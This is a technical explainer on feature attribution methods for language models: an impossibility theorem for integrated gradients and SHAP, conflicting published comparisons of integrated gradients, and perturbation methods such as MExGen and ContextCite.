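### A limit that no benchmark removes

A method that passes every test above may still fail on another question, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove for a large family of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including IG and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of functions equal the sum of the scores for each function. The result also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, such as those that neural networks can represent.

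An example with one feature shows why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A returns $x$. Model B rises linearly from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls linearly to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for the feature in each model. That score doesn't show whether reducing the feature from 1 to 0.8 would lower the output. The change would lower model A's output from 1 to 0.8 but raise model B's from 1 to 1.2.

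The two models get the same score, so a rule that uses only the score must answer "yes" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is right about model A with probability $q$ and about model B with probability $1-q$. These add up to 1, so on average the rule does no better than a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a model that sums a separate function of each feature, IG and SHAP give each feature the score of its own function. More integration steps would not help, since both scores are already exact.

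The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not how often trained language models behave like model B. The scores are still meaningful, because the score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changes between baseline and input. Plain gradients fall outside the theorem because they aren't complete, and by definition they measure the effect of very small changes. For a specific question about a larger change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input, which in the example takes one extra run at 0.8.

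### Conflicting verdicts on integrated gradients

Published comparisons rank IG anywhere from first to no better than chance. It came first in *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which uses token attribution to steer a model's behaviour. The method finds the tokens that most favour a good answer over a bad one, and those that most favour the bad one, then masks each group. It uses the resulting shifts in the model's internal activations to compute a direction, which it adds to the activations when the model runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text was 59.8% when IG chose the tokens. It was 58.2% with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, 55.4% with plain gradients, 52.8% with random tokens and 50.1% without steering.

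In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper, Datta, Wang and colleagues also favour IG, concluding that it reliably captures how individual examples in a prompt influence the prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients.

| Who ran the comparison | Models | Target score for IG | Baseline and steps | Metric | Result for IG |
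|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, whose steering method uses IG | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference between two answers' log-probabilities | Zero or mask, 5 | Accuracy after steering | Best of three |
| Datta and colleagues, who study IG | – | – | – | Influence of examples in a prompt | Reliable |
| Ye and colleagues, no new method | Six models, 2B to 27B | Probability of the answer | Zero, Captum's default | Finding the decisive example | Worst gradient method |
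| Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, who propose a test | Gemma-2B, two versions | Two labels, scaled separately | Zero, 5 | Rewrites needed to flip the label | Near random |
| Bastings and colleagues, who propose a test | BERT, LSTM | Logit or probability | Several, 100 or 1,000 | Finding planted tokens | Poor on BERT, good on LSTM |
| Huang and Chan, who propose Grad-ELLM | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Inseq's default | Inseq's default, 16 | Corrected Soft-NS and Soft-NC | Mostly mid-table |
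| Sanyal and Ren, who propose DIG | Sentiment classifiers | Classifier output | Padding | Deletion tests, human ratings | Below DIG |
| Enguehard, who proposes SIG | BERT and relatives | Classifier output | Mask | Masking tests | Below SIG, above DIG |

The Jacobian Scopes, GIM and AttnLRP papers also report that their methods usually beat IG. People who propose a method have a reason to tune it carefully and run its rivals on default settings, so the three comparisons that don't propose a rival attribution method deserve more weight. In all three, a simple gradient norm beat IG on transformers.

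Bastings and colleagues, like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, summed the signed integrated gradients (IG) values over each embedding but took the norm of the plain gradient. On BERT, the signed mean of the plain gradient also did badly, so part of IG's poor performance may come from summing signed values rather than from integrating along a path. Huang and Chan used Inseq, which takes an L2 norm for both methods by default, and their scores were close. On corrected Soft-NS, IG averaged 0.504 and the gradient 0.500 on Llama, and 0.458 and 0.467 on Mistral. The use of a sum can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues took a norm for IG too and it still trailed gradient times input in most of their tests. The missing experiment would run IG and the plain gradient with both a signed sum and a norm, on the same contrastive target and with enough steps for IG to converge.

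The favourable results are equally open to doubt. Steering accuracy measures whether masking the chosen tokens yields a useful direction, which a method can help to find without ranking the tokens faithfully. Even choosing tokens at random produced 2.7 of the 9.7 points gained. However, five steps were enough for this purpose, so a small number of steps does not by itself explain the bad results elsewhere. Datta and colleagues reach the opposite verdict to Ye and colleagues, but the two kinds of method would also agree in preferring later examples if both were biased towards the end of the prompt.

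### Removing the text itself

The simplest way to check an attribution is to remove parts of the prompt and re-score the original answer. This needs no gradients, baseline vector or path, but it takes one model run for each part removed. For a document with 40 sentences of 20 words each, removing one word at a time takes 800 runs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' MExGen framework saves runs by starting with large units. It can score the 40 sentences, then split only the three most important into words. If it removes one unit at a time, the first round takes 40 runs and the second takes 97, one for each of the 37 remaining sentences and 60 words. MExGen can also remove small groups of units. One version estimates Shapley values from each unit's neighbours, and another fits a linear model to about ten runs per unit. In tests on summaries and question answering, MExGen found the parts that mattered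 to the output more often than two existing perturbation methods that used at least as many runs. The tests didn't compare it with gradient methods.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs further. It removes a random half of the sentences, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random halves. It then fits a sparse linear model, which gives most sentences a weight of zero, to predict the answer's log-odds from which sentences were present. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, 32 runs are often enough even for a long document. Testing the fitted model on new random removals shows how far to trust its weights.

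Removing one unit at a time, as occlusion does, gives no credit to two sentences that both state the price. Removing a random half of the units at a time reduces the problem. Suppose the answer has a value of 1 if at least one of the two sentences remains and 0 otherwise. The value is always 1 when the first sentence is present and 1 half the time when it is missing, so a linear fit gives each sentence 0.5. With five copies, the other four are all missing in only one case in 16, so each copy gets 0.06 and a sparse fit may drop them all. MExGen's neighbour-based version can't detect two copies that are too far apart in the text, because it never removes both together.

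A model's prior assumptions can hide evidence in the same way. Ye and colleagues designed their prompts so that no one could deduce the rule without the decisive example, yet erasing that example often had little effect. They traced this to the model's prior assumptions by checking what Gemma-2-2B answered without the example.

| Choice between two rules | Correct without the example, rule A | Correct without the example, rule B | Erasure ranks the example first |
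|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98% | 0.5% | 56% |
| Verb ending in "-ing", or first word "The" | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Contains an adjective, or has title capitals | 69% | 32% | 51% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 35% | 66% | 92% |

In the first two tasks, the model assumed rule A unless something contradicted it. Rule A was correct half the time, and in those cases the model gave the right answer even without the example, so erasure could detect the example's importance only in the other half. The adjective task fits this explanation less well, because the model's preference there was weaker but erasure did no better.

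Removing groups of sentences can uncover redundancy in the prompt, but the number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. A document with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Removing text also cannot delete an assumption that the model learned in training. To detect one, an analyst has to replace the evidence with something that contradicts it, such as a different price or an example of the other rule, and check whether the answer changes to match.
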